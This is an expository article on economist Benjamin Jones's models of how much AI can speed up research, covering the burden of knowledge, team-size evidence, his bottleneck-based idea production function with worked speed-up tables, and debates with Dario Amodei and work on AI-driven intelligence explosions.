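# Benjamin F. Jones on whether artificial intelligence can speed up scientific discovery

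## Who Benjamin Jones is and why he thinks AI could help researchers

Benjamin F. Jones is an American economist who studies where new ideas come from and how they make people richer and healthier. He holds a chair in entrepreneurship at the Kellogg School of Management, the business school of Northwestern University. In recent years he has worked on the question of how much artificial intelligence (AI) can speed up research and development (R&D). His answer has two halves. AI can search more widely, and combine more ideas, than any single researcher can. But research consists of many different tasks, and the tasks AI cannot do will limit how much faster discovery goes. (He is not Charles I. Jones of Stanford, a growth economist who also writes about AI and has written with him.)

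Jones moved from engineering to economics. He recalls being on his way to Oxford for a doctorate in turbomachinery when he realized how narrow a life's work it would be, and he switched subjects. He tells this story in Statecraft's *Does Anyone in Government Care About Productivity Growth?*, an interview for the newsletter of the Institute for Progress, a think tank where he is a fellow. He later worked at the US Treasury as special assistant to Lawrence Summers during the Asian financial crisis, then took a doctorate in economics. According to his author page, AI Frontiers' *Benjamin Jones*, he was senior economist for macroeconomics at the White House Council of Economic Advisers in 2010–2011.

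### Why the effect on research could matter most

Jones starts from what economists call the idea production function, which relates what goes into research (people, machines, money) to the progress that comes out. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) lets progress mean anything from something as narrow as working out the shape of one protein to something as broad as how long people live. The rate of progress is how fast the chosen outcome improves, and the question is whether AI raises that rate for a given research budget.

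In *AI in Research & Development*, a San Francisco Fed talk in April 2026, Jones said that speeding up research may turn out to be AI's most important economic effect. US income per person is 18 to 20 times what it was in 1870, and Americans live about 35 years longer. Very little of that came from doing more of what people did in 1870. For example, crossing the country took five or six months by wagon and now takes under five hours by jet, an improvement that more wagons could not have produced.

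AI's effect on research differs from its effect on ordinary work. Suppose AI makes factories and offices 10 percent more productive, once. At the usual growth rate of about 2 percent a year, that one-time gain equals five years' growth. Now suppose AI in research lifts growth from 2 to 2.5 percent a year. After twenty years the economy is also about 10 percent larger than it would have been, and the gap keeps widening.

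R&D takes up around 3 percent of the economy, and Jones puts the benefit to society at $5 or more for every dollar spent. The estimate goes back to a paper he wrote with Summers, *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020). In its basic calculation, a country stops all R&D for one year, which saves that year's research budget but loses one year of growth for good. If growth is 1.8 percent and future income is discounted at 5 percent a year, the loss is worth 0.018 / 0.05 = 0.36 of a year's GDP, while the saving is 0.03. The ratio is 12, so each research dollar returns $12.

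Jones and Summers then lowered this estimate because research takes years to pay off and firms must buy new equipment to use new ideas. Even on very conservative assumptions, they found it hard to get the return below $4. Counting health gains or benefits to other countries raised it again, in some versions above $20. The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that growth would stop without deliberate spending on innovation, though some improvement surely comes from people getting better at their jobs. It also gives the average return on all research spending, which may be higher than the return on the next dollar.

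In the Statecraft interview, Jones explains that research is underfunded despite its high return because whoever has a new idea captures only a fraction of its value. Apple made money from the iPhone, but so did thousands of app developers who paid nothing towards inventing it. A published scientific finding usually earns its author no money. So markets underinvest, and governments have to make up the difference. Jones thinks the United States could easily double its R&D, and he complains that public research funding is near a 70-year low as a share of GDP, but he has had little success persuading politicians. AI appeals to him in large part because, if research money stays scarce, a tool that gets more research out of each dollar would bring some of the gains of a bigger budget.

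### The burden of knowledge

Jones's optimism about AI rests on an older, more pessimistic idea he calls the burden of knowledge. Jones (2009) set it out formally in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*. Knowledge accumulates across generations, but every child starts from nothing, so a would-be inventor today has more to learn before reaching the frontier than one in 1900 had. He can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or master a narrower field, which leaves him dependent on other people for the rest. Either way, he can do less alone. Jones gives the example of turbomachinery, where an expert may spend a career on how to drill the cooling holes in turbine blades.

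He tested the idea with US patent records from the last quarter of the twentieth century. The age at which inventors got their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. Specialization, which he measured by how rarely inventors switched technical fields, rose by about 6 percent per decade. The number of inventors per patent rose by about 17 percent per decade.

In fields with more prior knowledge, inventors were more specialized and worked in larger teams but, surprisingly, did not start any later. Jones argues that this is because people choose their fields. If a field demanded extra years of study for the same reward, newcomers would go elsewhere, so people in fields with more to learn narrow their focus instead of studying longer. The same mechanism offers an answer to the well-known puzzle of why productivity growth did not speed up during the twentieth century even though the number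 of researchers grew enormously, since it implies that each researcher could do less.

Jones grants that other things could also raise the age of first achievement. American biomedical researchers now win their first major federal grant as lead investigator at about 44 or 45, and when asked how much of that delay comes from the burden of knowledge, he said he had no good answer. Some of it reflects the large, well-established generation ahead of them. Quantum physics is better evidence for his mechanism. When new experiments overturned classical physics in the early twentieth century, much of the old learning stopped mattering, and many of the field's discoverers were in their twenties. Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral examination because he knew so little classical theory, and soon afterwards he wrote one of the founding papers of quantum theory. As the amount of quantum theory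 to learn grew, the age at which physicists made their discoveries rose again.

More recently, Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues (2025), including Jones, studied what happens when researchers leave their specialty. *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, published in *Nature*, covers about 26 million papers and well over a million patents. The team scored each paper by how much the journals it cites differ from those its authors had cited before, from 0 for the same mix to 1 for no overlap. (For patents they compared technology classes.) Authors who stayed closest to their earlier work produced a paper in the top 5 percent of its field and year by citations 7.4 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent for those who moved farthest. Jones calls this loss the pivot penalty. In the San Francisco Fed talk, he showed that the decline with distance was steeper in the 1990s than in the 1970s, and steeper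 again in the 2010s.

An anonymous reviewer of an earlier draft, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data and the breadth of the result but raised other possible explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals tend to publish. Hill and colleagues also found the penalty when outside events led researchers to change direction, such as retractions that undermined a line of work and the COVID-19 pandemic, which drew scientists into a new one. This partly rules out the explanation that researchers change direction when their work is already going badly. Citations cannot show whether newcomers do worse work or whether the field's insiders just give them less attention.

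### A machine that has read everything

If people cannot draw on a wide range of knowledge, a machine that can should have an advantage over them. Jones reaches this conclusion through two accounts of creativity.

In one account, discovery is search. He pictures a researcher in an endless hallway of closed doors, where looking behind each one takes effort. Most lead to broom closets and a very few to palaces. People try the doors near their own expertise because they have no idea which of the doors farther along are worth opening. In the other account, discovery is combination, and every new thing is a new mixture of old things. There are too many possible mixtures for anyone to try them all. From 100 ingredients one can make 161,700 different sets of three and about 75 million sets of five. People use experience to judge which ingredients might go together, but they can do this only for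 ingredients they know well, and the burden of knowledge means that each person knows a shrinking share of all the ingredients.

The strongest form of his case for AI is that it relieves exactly this constraint. Large language models train on text from every field, so they can draw on knowledge that no one person, and perhaps no affordable team, could bring together. A query costs very little, so researchers can accept many bad guesses for each good one. And because the constraint has been tightening for a century, relieving it should be worth more now than in Einstein's day. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) build on much the same idea. They see the central difficulty of frontier science as searching enormous spaces of possible combinations, and AI's promise as predicting where to look.

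Jones's favorite example is GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that proposes new crystalline materials. Its developers trained it on the roughly 48,000 known stable crystals, and it then proposed about 380,000 more that should also be stable. Jones shows the result in a bar chart, with the new bars about ten times as tall as the old ones.

"Stable" here means that, according to a calculation, the crystal would not break down into other compounds. The calculation does not tell a chemist how to make the crystal or what it would be good for. When GNoME's developers published in 2023, other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. This is good evidence that the method can predict real materials, though 736 is only about 0.2 percent of the list. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri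 examined a sample of the proposals and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and many contained radioactive elements too scarce for any practical purpose. GNoME is therefore a good example of AI making the search for candidates easier, but a poor example of a tenfold gain in materials.

Another difficulty with the example is that GNoME works inside a single field. Jones's argument from the burden of knowledge is about reaching across fields, which requires general language models. He drew this distinction himself in the San Francisco Fed talk, saying that the most successful AI discovery tools so far were specialized ones such as GNoME and AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein shapes. An economist could ask a general model about quantum mechanics, but the model also made mistakes that the economist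 was badly placed to notice. Errors are therefore hardest to catch in fields the researcher doesn't know, which is where a general model would be most useful. Even rare errors can be serious, because a system that is right 98 percent of the time would do very well on an exam but could still destroy a rocket.

His other reservation is that choosing a direction is only the start of a project. Somebody still has to make the material, test it and find a use for it, and a better supply of candidates does not by itself speed up that work. Agrawal and colleagues see a slightly different limit. They divide research into generating questions, ideas and designs and then testing them. Their working assumption is that human judgment will remain indispensable at some stage of this process for roughly the next ten years, especially where data are scarce, though they allow that AI may eventually acquire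 such judgment.

### Will teams get smaller?

Jones expects that AI will shrink human research teams, other things equal. Researchers look for partners partly because they need knowledge they lack themselves. The two Wright brothers could build an airplane on their own, but the engines of a modern airliner draw on some thirty doctoral disciplines. If an AI can supply some of the missing knowledge, a project needs fewer people. Jones already gives an AI some of the jobs he used to give a research assistant. He said he had heard that team sizes were now falling, but warned his audience that this was hearsay.

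Alsudais (2026), in *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers*, tracked the share of papers with a single author on arXiv, the site where many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their work. The share fell every year from 2015 to 2024, from 20.6 percent to 10.9 percent, and then began to rise. By the third quarter of 2026 it had reached 17.0 percent, compared with 11.1 percent a year earlier.

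Papers with several authors also grew during this striking reversal. In the first quarter of 2026 they were up 17 percent on the year before, a faster rise than a year earlier, while solo papers were up 44 percent. The reversal therefore does not show that teams are breaking up. Some of the solo papers may be ones that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, but Alsudais makes no claim about the cause.

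Matsui (2026), in *Return of the solo author*, covers more of science, with over 300 million works in 26 fields. He compared the trend in solo authorship before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The long decline slowed or reversed in 23 fields, although the solo share began to rise in only 11. The average number of authors also stopped rising or fell in most fields, but less consistently. The change in trend was strong in computer science, psychology and mathematics, but absent in chemistry and physics, where people have to run the instruments. One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing coauthors, and it is difficult to explain as a general after-effect of the pandemic.

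AI may have replaced coauthors who helped with the English, which is a more modest kind of substitution than the one Jones has in mind. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) reports that in 2022 papers in *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that publishes across the sciences, had about 6.6 authors on average, whether or not the first author was a native English speaker. Between 2022 and 2025, teams shrank only where the first author was not a native speaker. However, the literature review in *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) cites work by Hosseinioun and colleagues in which AI was associated with a shift of resources towards larger teams.

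Jones looks right about solo work and may be right about teams in general, but his reason for expecting these changes has less support. If AI were lifting the burden of knowledge, people working alone with it should move further from their usual subjects, and Matsui finds that they do not. Researchers who wrote solo papers after 2022 stayed as close to their earlier subjects as those who kept writing with others, and the range of topics in their papers was 23 percent narrower. They seem to be using AI for the coding and data analysis while keeping to what they already know. A study of 41 million papers by James Evans of the University of Chicago and colleagues found something similar. According to FQxI's *Risky Business*, an article from a body that funds physics research, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the tools favored established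 fields over new ideas. Both studies rely largely on work from before 2026, done with weaker models than researchers have now, and the way scientists have used AI so far may reflect career incentives as much as what the tools could do.

### From "pretty bullish" to more cautious

In the Statecraft interview, which Metacast dates to 30 October 2024, Jones said he was "pretty bullish about AI". He hoped it would become a new combiner of ideas that could get past the burden of knowledge, and he found it uncanny how much it could already do. He then published the 2025 paper, which formally models how unfinished tasks hold back finished ones. In the San Francisco Fed talk, eighteen months after the interview, he spent the first half on the same hope. In the second half he discussed the many tasks that make up a research project, and said that from this angle he was more cautious about any radical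 acceleration.

Jones had refined his earlier view rather than reversed it, working out in more detail what stands between a good idea and a result. In 2024 he had already added that he was often totally wrong about technology. The idea that slow-moving activities hold back the whole runs through a chapter on AI and growth that he wrote with Philippe Aghion and Charles I. Jones in 2019. In 2026 he still found it exciting that AI might make scarce research money go further.

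Jones did not, however, mention his worry about security in the 2024 interview. When his host in San Francisco asked what society should spend its research money on, he said AI might help small groups build biological weapons, and that people might use it to find flaws in software and break into the financial system. He was also concerned about autonomous weapons. He said the great powers probably become less able to agree on rules for AI as they return to open rivalry, so the technology could be very good for the economy and still make the world more dangerous.

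## Jones's model of how much AI can speed up research

In his 2025 paper, Jones treats research as a set of tasks, each done by either a person or a machine. Developing a cancer drug, for example, means finding the mutation behind the tumor, working out how the protein involved behaves, finding a compound that disrupts it, and testing that compound in cells, animals and people. Machines include AI as well as microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. A laboratory has a fixed budget and spends it where it yields the most. Jones then asks how much faster progress becomes if machines get better at the tasks they already do, take over more tasks, or both.

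### From tasks to progress

The idea production function in the paper is:

Ż = ζ Z^φ [ ∫₀¹ r(j)^θ dj ]^(1/θ), with θ < 0

Z is the outcome, such as survival from a cancer, and Ż is its rate of progress. Each task has a label j from 0 to 1, and r(j) is the output of task j. The integral sums over all the tasks. ζ (zeta) is a constant that sets the scale. φ (phi) is positive if past progress makes further progress easier and negative if it makes it harder. θ (theta) is the bottleneck parameter.

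The part in square brackets, with its outer exponent, is a generalized mean, and θ sets which type of average it is. At θ = 1 it is the arithmetic mean. At θ = 0 it is the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of the numbers' reciprocals.

Suppose two equally important tasks have outputs of 1 and 100. Their arithmetic mean is 50.5, their geometric mean is 10, and their harmonic mean is 1.98. If the larger output grows without limit, so do the arithmetic and geometric means, but the harmonic mean stays below 2. A lower θ therefore means a stronger bottleneck, and as θ approaches minus infinity, the average approaches the smallest output. Jones sets θ = −1 in most of his examples, close to the value he and a colleague had estimated for the typical scientific field.

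### How the laboratory divides its budget

A task done by machines has output r(j) = m(j)x(j), where x(j) is the quantity of machines on the task and m(j) is how productive they are at it. A task done by people has output r(j) = H l(j), where l(j) is the quantity of labor and H is human productivity, which Jones assumes is the same at every task. A unit of machinery costs μ and a unit of labor costs w, so one unit of task output costs μ/m(j) from a machine and w/H from a person.

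People can do all the tasks, and the laboratory uses a machine for a task only if it costs no more than a person for the same output. The automation share, γ (gamma), is the fraction of tasks for which the laboratory uses machines. An AI that can do a task but costs more than a researcher does not raise γ.

The best way to divide a budget D is to spend on each task in proportion to its unit cost raised to the power b, where b = θ/(θ − 1). When θ = −1, b is 1/2, so spending follows the square root of cost. If one task becomes 100 times cheaper, the laboratory spends a tenth as much on it, relative to the other tasks, and still gets ten times as much of it. The money it saves goes to the tasks that are still expensive. With the budget divided in this way, the rate of progress is:

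Ż = ζ Z^φ D / [ γ(μ/M)^b + (1 − γ)(w/H)^b ]^(1/b)

M is machine productivity, another generalized mean, taken over all the m(j), in which weak machines count heavily. D multiplies everything else, so doubling the budget doubles progress, and an AI that makes research 2.25 times faster has the same effect as a budget 2.25 times as large. This is a generous assumption, since laboratories with more money may duplicate one another's work.

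Jones's main examples start with machines doing half the tasks and taking a third of the budget. With θ = −1, machines must then be four times as cost-effective as people. For example, a unit of output might cost $1 from a machine and $4 from a person. The square roots of these costs are 1 and 2, so the laboratory spends $1 on machine tasks for every $2 on human tasks, which matches the one-third budget share. The bracket in the formula equals ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5. Since 1/b is 2, any improvement in AI speeds up research by a factor of (1.5 / the bracket's new value)².

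### Is a third of the budget really for machines?

Jones takes the machine expenditure share of one third from US and OECD statistics, in which labor accounts for about two thirds of R&D spending. Other official figures are similar. Labor made up 69 percent of the cost of US companies' domestic R&D in 2021, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*. The center's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference* lists $681 billion of domestic R&D that companies paid for themselves in 2023, of which 66 percent went to salaries, stock compensation and temporary staff.

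Most of the remaining third, however, does not pay for machines. Equipment, leases and depreciation, which include the cost of buildings, come to only about 7 percent of the 2023 total. The rest of that third, which probably includes some computing, went on materials, contract research, licenses and a large "all other costs" item. For universities, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) puts capital equipment at between 3 and 20 percent of R&D spending, depending on the field, with chemistry, materials science and physics at around 15 percent.

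Jones acknowledges that much non-labor spending goes to structures and materials that AI could not obviously replace. One third is therefore an upper estimate for his purposes, and he also works out what happens if AI can improve only part of that share.

### Better machines and wider automation

In the first case, machines improve but take over no new tasks. A small improvement speeds up research in proportion to the machine expenditure share. If machines become 1 percent more productive, progress becomes about a third of a percent faster. Further improvements add less and less, because machines take up a smaller share of the budget as they improve. In Jones's example, progress becomes 1.23 times as fast if machine productivity doubles, 1.68 times as fast if it is multiplied by 10, and 2.04 times as fast if it is multiplied by 100.

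Infinitely productive machines would speed up research by a factor of only 2.25. Machine tasks would then cost nothing, so the bracket would fall from 1.5 to 1, and 1.5² = 2.25. The same limit follows from the budget, because two thirds of today's spending goes to tasks that remain expensive, and (2/3)^−2 = 2.25. If machines account for a share s of today's spending, the limit is (1 − s)^(−1/b).

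This still assumes that AI makes every machine infinitely productive, including telescopes and centrifuges. If AI does only half the machine tasks, it makes a sixth of today's spending unnecessary, and research goes (5/6)^−2 = 1.44 times as fast. If one counts only the 7 percent that US companies spend on equipment, leases and depreciation, even infinitely productive machines would speed up research by just 16 percent.

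If machines instead take over every human task but get no better, all tasks cost $1 per unit, the bracket again falls to 1, and progress is again 2.25 times as fast. This matches the gain from infinitely productive machines only by coincidence. In general, full automation speeds up progress by a factor of (γ/s)^(1/b), here (½ ÷ ⅓)², which depends on how much cheaper machines are than people to begin with. If machines were only just worth using, γ and s would be equal, and automating all of research would not speed it up.

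Either kind of advance alone therefore makes research a little over twice as fast, but the two together can speed it up far more. If AI is infinitely productive and takes over 25 percent of human tasks, people keep three quarters of the work that now takes up two thirds of the budget. This remaining work accounts for half of today's spending, so research is (1/2)^−2 = 4 times as fast. If AI takes over 90 percent, the remaining human work accounts for only a fifteenth of today's spending, and research is 15² = 225 times as fast.

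The full formula allows for any combination. Let λ (lambda) be the factor by which machine productivity rises and ρ (rho) the fraction of present human tasks that people keep. Progress then speeds up by a factor of:

[ λ^(−b) × s × (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ + ρ(1 − s) ]^(−1/b)

The first term is the cost of the machine tasks, old and new, and the second is the cost of the tasks people still do. With Jones's starting values, the speed-ups are:

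| Share of present human tasks AI takes over | Machines no better | 10 times better | 100 times better | Infinitely good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 75% | 1.8 | 8.1 | 20 | 36 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | no limit |

In the 25 percent row, replacing machines that are 100 times better with infinitely good ones raises the speed-up only from 3.4 to 4. Keeping machines at 100 times better but widening their reach from 25 to 75 percent raises it to 20.

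### What transformative AI would take

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The Industrial Revolution raised economic growth to roughly 10 to 20 times its pre-1700 rate. Jones therefore counts AI as transformative for a given outcome if it makes progress on that outcome ten times faster.

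If machines are infinitely productive, the first term of the formula is zero, which leaves (2ρ/3)^−2 = 10. Then 2ρ/3 must equal 1/√10, or about 0.316, and ρ is about 0.47. AI therefore has to take over at least 53 percent of present human research tasks, however capable it is. If it took over exactly half, the speed-up would be at most ninefold. People in this model are equally productive at every task, so each human task takes the same amount of their time, and 53 percent of tasks is just over half of the hours that researchers now work.

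Just above the threshold, at 55 percent, machines would need to be about 1,000 times more productive than today. The requirement drops to about 100 times at 60 percent and about 10 times at 80 percent. If AI took over everything, machines between four and five times as productive as now would be enough.

Jones concludes that, beyond a certain point, how many research tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. Even the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" imagined by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would not make research ten times as fast if people still had to do more than half of their present tasks. Jones thinks that research 1.2 or 1.5 times as fast would still matter enormously in the long run.

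The 53 percent figure depends on the bottleneck parameter, θ. AI would need to take over about 30 percent of human tasks if bottlenecks were weaker (θ = −1/2) and about 68 percent if they were stronger (θ = −2).

It also depends on the very favorable assumption that equipment, such as microscopes and particle accelerators, becomes infinitely productive along with the AI. Jones notes that large multiples would be harder to reach without this assumption, and his formula can be used to calculate how much harder. If AI can improve only half the machine tasks, as before, a sixth of today's budget goes to equipment that stays as it is. Automating 90 percent of human tasks then speeds up research 18 times instead of 225 times. The threshold for transformative AI rises from 53 to 78 percent, and even an infinitely capable AI that did all the human work could not speed up research more than 36 times.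 This calculation is more realistic for fields that depend on expensive experiments, while Jones's original figures are more accurate for mathematics or software, where nearly all the work is thinking and computing.

### Why the talk gives 2 and the paper gives 4

In his San Francisco Fed talk, Jones used a simpler example that appears to conflict with these numbers. He supposed that every task in cancer research has a productivity of 1 and that AI makes half of them infinitely productive. The harmonic mean of 1 and infinity is 2, so research goes only twice as fast. If people and machines cost the same to begin with, the paper's formula gives 4 instead of 2 for the same case.

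The difference arises because the talk keeps the amount of work on the remaining tasks the same, while the paper lets the laboratory shift its budget. The laboratory no longer has to pay for the half of the tasks that has become free, so it spends its whole budget on the other half and gets twice as much of that work done. Combined with the doubled output from AI, this gives a fourfold gain.

Which of the two answers is better depends on whether the extra money can buy more research. One laboratory can hire more people, but if AI freed up money in every laboratory at once, they would all compete for the same specialists, who take many years to train, and part of the money would go into higher salaries. The earlier example of machines that are infinitely productive at their present tasks relies on such hiring, since the laboratory spends 50 percent more on people. If it could not find any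 more people, research would be 1.5 times as fast, not 2.25.

Jones keeps wages and machine prices fixed on the grounds that R&D is a small part of the economy. This is a good reason to think research will not change wages in general, but a weaker reason to think structural biologists' wages will stay the same when every drug company wants to hire more of them.

### Fading gains and feedback

All these multiples describe the initial speed-up for a given budget. How the speed-up changes afterwards depends on φ. For the many outcomes that grow by a percentage each year, such as income per person, the boost to growth fades whenever φ is below 1. If φ is zero and AI makes research ten times as productive, growth starts at ten times its old rate but falls to five times by the time the outcome has doubled, because the same yearly gain is then a smaller percentage. Jones cites evidence that φ is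 below 1 both for the economy as a whole and for Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

Jones also keeps the list of tasks fixed, although new research tools may create new work for people. He credits this point to the economist Bronwyn Hall, who wrote a discussion of the paper. If every automated task created a new task for people, the automation share would rise more slowly than one would expect from AI's progress.

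The most important omission works in the other direction. Jones takes the automation share and machine productivity as given, so in his model faster research never leads to better AI. AI companies report that AI is speeding up their research, and economists have begun to model this feedback. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has two quantities much like Jones's: the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and how much research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. Progress in AI raises both, which in turn speeds up AI research, so a single jump in capability of the kind Jones studies could set off others.

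The same paper also points out a problem with treating skill and quantity as interchangeable. Its benchmark model implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT model. Jones's formula has a similar weakness. It includes machines only through μ/M, the cost of a unit of their work, so an AI that is 100 times cheaper has the same effect as one that is 100 times more productive. This may be nearly true for running simulations, but it is much harder to believe for choosing the right hypothesis.

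Investment in research equipment and economic growth can reinforce each other. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated how much computing power and skilled people contributed to progress on two computer-vision problems, using 151 deep-learning models from 2012 to 2021. A competitive research sector that worked this way would be about five times as capital-intensive as US science and engineering research. Equipment can accumulate much faster than the number of scientists can grow, so each scientist would have more of it. This would raise economic growth, which would pay for still more equipment. They calculated that if deep learning spread throughout US research, productivity would grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as its average over the previous 70 years. Their growth model uses the geometric case, θ = 0, where bottlenecks are weaker than Jones assumes, but it also includes a growing stock of equipment,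 which Jones's fixed budget rules out.

Bottlenecks could stop these loops as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers cases where AI research still needs people, computing power or data that AI cannot supply, so that better AI no longer leads to faster progress. Higher output may help by funding more computing power and data.

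## How strong the bottlenecks are, in research and in the economy

Most of Jones's numbers depend on setting the bottleneck parameter, θ, at −1. At that value, infinitely productive machines that took over no new tasks would make research 2.25 times as fast, whereas they would speed it up without limit if θ were 0. His case against a radical acceleration therefore depends on how good his reasons are for thinking that θ is close to −1.

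### Evidence from research teams

Jones's one direct estimate of how strong the bottlenecks are comes from a study of teamwork, *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention* (2019), which he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. The study uses 24 million research articles and 3.9 million US patents. Because most researchers work with different partners over a career, and sometimes alone, the two economists could estimate how many citations each person's work tends to attract. They then looked at how team members' individual citation impact combines in their joint work.

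Two coauthors with scores of 10 and 2 have an arithmetic mean of 6 and a harmonic mean of about 3.3. The closer the team's result comes to 3.3, the more the weaker member holds it back. Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. By Jones's summary, θ was below zero in every field and about −1, the harmonic mean, in the median field.

The study varied the people in a team, not the machines. Jones notes this in a footnote and adds that the same analytic principles apply. The mathematics does carry over, but bottlenecks between tasks may differ in strength from bottlenecks between people. Two coauthors may share a dozen tasks, and one can often step in where the other is struggling. A telescope cannot replace a centrifuge, so bottlenecks between tasks could well be stronger. They could also be weaker, and we can't tell which from the 2019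 data.

Researchers also choose their coauthors, and Ahmadpoor and Jones found that they mostly team up with others of similar impact. Very unequal teams are therefore uncommon and may be unusual in other ways, as when a professor publishes with a student. The formula assumes that θ would stay the same even if machines became a thousand times more productive than today's, a far larger difference than the differences among researchers.

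Jones also argues more generally from Amdahl's law in computer science, under which a system's overall speed is a weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts. This is exactly the case θ = −1. If half of a program's running time cannot be shortened, the program can never run more than twice as fast. Research is similar to the extent that its steps have to happen in sequence.

Jones also argues that in many research projects, as in a rocket, one failed part ruins the whole. This shows that θ is zero or lower, but not how much lower. At θ = 0 a single failure is also fatal, yet unlimited improvement in some tasks still brings unlimited progress. The argument therefore cannot support the speed limits in his paper, which need θ to be clearly negative.

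### What better instruments did for research

Jones uses history to judge the size of θ. If some important research task became vastly easier and progress did not explode, θ is probably low. His example from economics is statistical software. A computer can run a regression on a million observations in seconds. Jones told his San Francisco Fed audience that doing it by hand would take him his whole life, and he would get it wrong. Data analysis is a large part of economists' work, but he sees no sudden speedup in their understanding of the economy.

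He makes the same point about telescopes and microscopes, which improve on the human eye almost infinitely. Astronomers still struggle with dark matter and dark energy, and biologists with many diseases. AlphaFold made one early step of drug design far easier but left the many experimental steps unchanged. According to Jones, Bronwyn Hall, who published a comment on the paper (Hall 2025), describes how computing radically advanced key tasks in particle physics while people still did a high share of the important ones.

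These examples are persuasive about individual tools but are only a rough guide to θ. Jones admits that the rate of progress in economics is hard to measure. The number of unsolved puzzles is a poor measure, because good instruments reveal new ones. Astronomers, for example, know about dark energy only because their telescopes were good enough to detect it.

Another explanation, also suggested by Jones's own work, is that research may have become harder as the tools improved, so that the two effects roughly cancelled out. Nicholas Bloom, Charles I. Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The model represents this effect with φ, which governs whether past progress makes further progress easier, rather than with θ. Either parameter could explain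 decades of steady progress with ever better tools. A sudden advance such as AlphaFold is a cleaner test, since biology did not become much harder in so short a time, but new drugs take so long to develop that its full effect is not yet visible.

Each instrument also did only one kind of work superbly and left everything else to people. Jones can fairly conclude that excelling at a few tasks is not enough. But we can learn little from the history of instruments about a technology that might choose research questions, write analysis code and plan experiments all by itself.

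### Can intelligence find a way round?

Dario Amodei expects AI to speed up scientific discovery. Jones opens his paper by quoting him and borrows his phrase "marginal returns to intelligence", and the two agree on a good deal. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei rejects the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world within days. He notes that cells take time to grow and that experiments often have to follow one another. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict, and laws and habits are slow to change.

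Although these limits bind tightly at first, he thinks, unlike Jones, that over time intelligence "increasingly routes around" all of them except physical laws, which are absolute. An AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. It might also speed up the construction of a larger particle accelerator or help improve the clinical trial system.

Amodei also objects to treating AI as a tool for analyzing data. He imagines a virtual biologist that does everything a biologist does, including running experiments through laboratory robots or by telling people what to do. He argues that perhaps more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries made about once a year, usually new tools or techniques such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast with many more talented researchers. A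 small number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.

The CRISPR example is good evidence that insight was sometimes what research lacked, but it was chosen with hindsight, and biologists in the 1980s knew of many other curiosities that led nowhere. A tenfold rise in breakthroughs also doesn't tell us how much faster medicine would improve. Suppose half the work is making breakthroughs and half is turning them into treatments, and AI makes only the breakthroughs come ten times as fast. Progress would be 5.5 times as fast if we took a simple average of the two speeds, but 1.8 times as fast if we took a harmonic mean, with the same amount of work on each half.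 Amodei answers that most of the rest of biology follows from the breakthroughs, which amounts to saying that turning them into treatments is not much of a bottleneck.

Jones's framework covers the argument that AI could find ways around bottlenecks. If a computer model makes an animal experiment unnecessary, AI has taken over that task, and the automation share rises. Jones agrees that a high enough automation share brings very large gains. But if AI only tells people which experiment to run, people still run it, so that task has not been automated.

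This reply is correct, but it makes the bottleneck thesis harder to test, because if every escape from a bottleneck counts as automation, no escape can be evidence against the thesis. The remaining question is how quickly AI can take over or remove the tasks that hold research back. Amodei thinks it could do so within years in biology, but Jones's paper contains no estimate of the speed.

Amodei is more cautious than Jones about delays that money can't shorten. In Jones's model, enough money always relieves a bottleneck, but even ten laboratories can't find out in six months whether patients survive for five years.

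### When AI improves AI

In 2024, Amodei expected AI to help build better AI, but with diminishing returns that would make the effect smaller than one might imagine. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) take the possibility of a larger effect seriously in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their coauthors include Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Anton Korinek, an editor of the book for which Jones wrote his paper.

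They argue that once AI can do AI research as well as an expert, a single leading company would have enough computing power, at today's running costs, for the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. These AI researchers would improve the software, which would make the AI workforce larger and more capable. This cycle could repeat very quickly because a company can put improved software to work almost at once.

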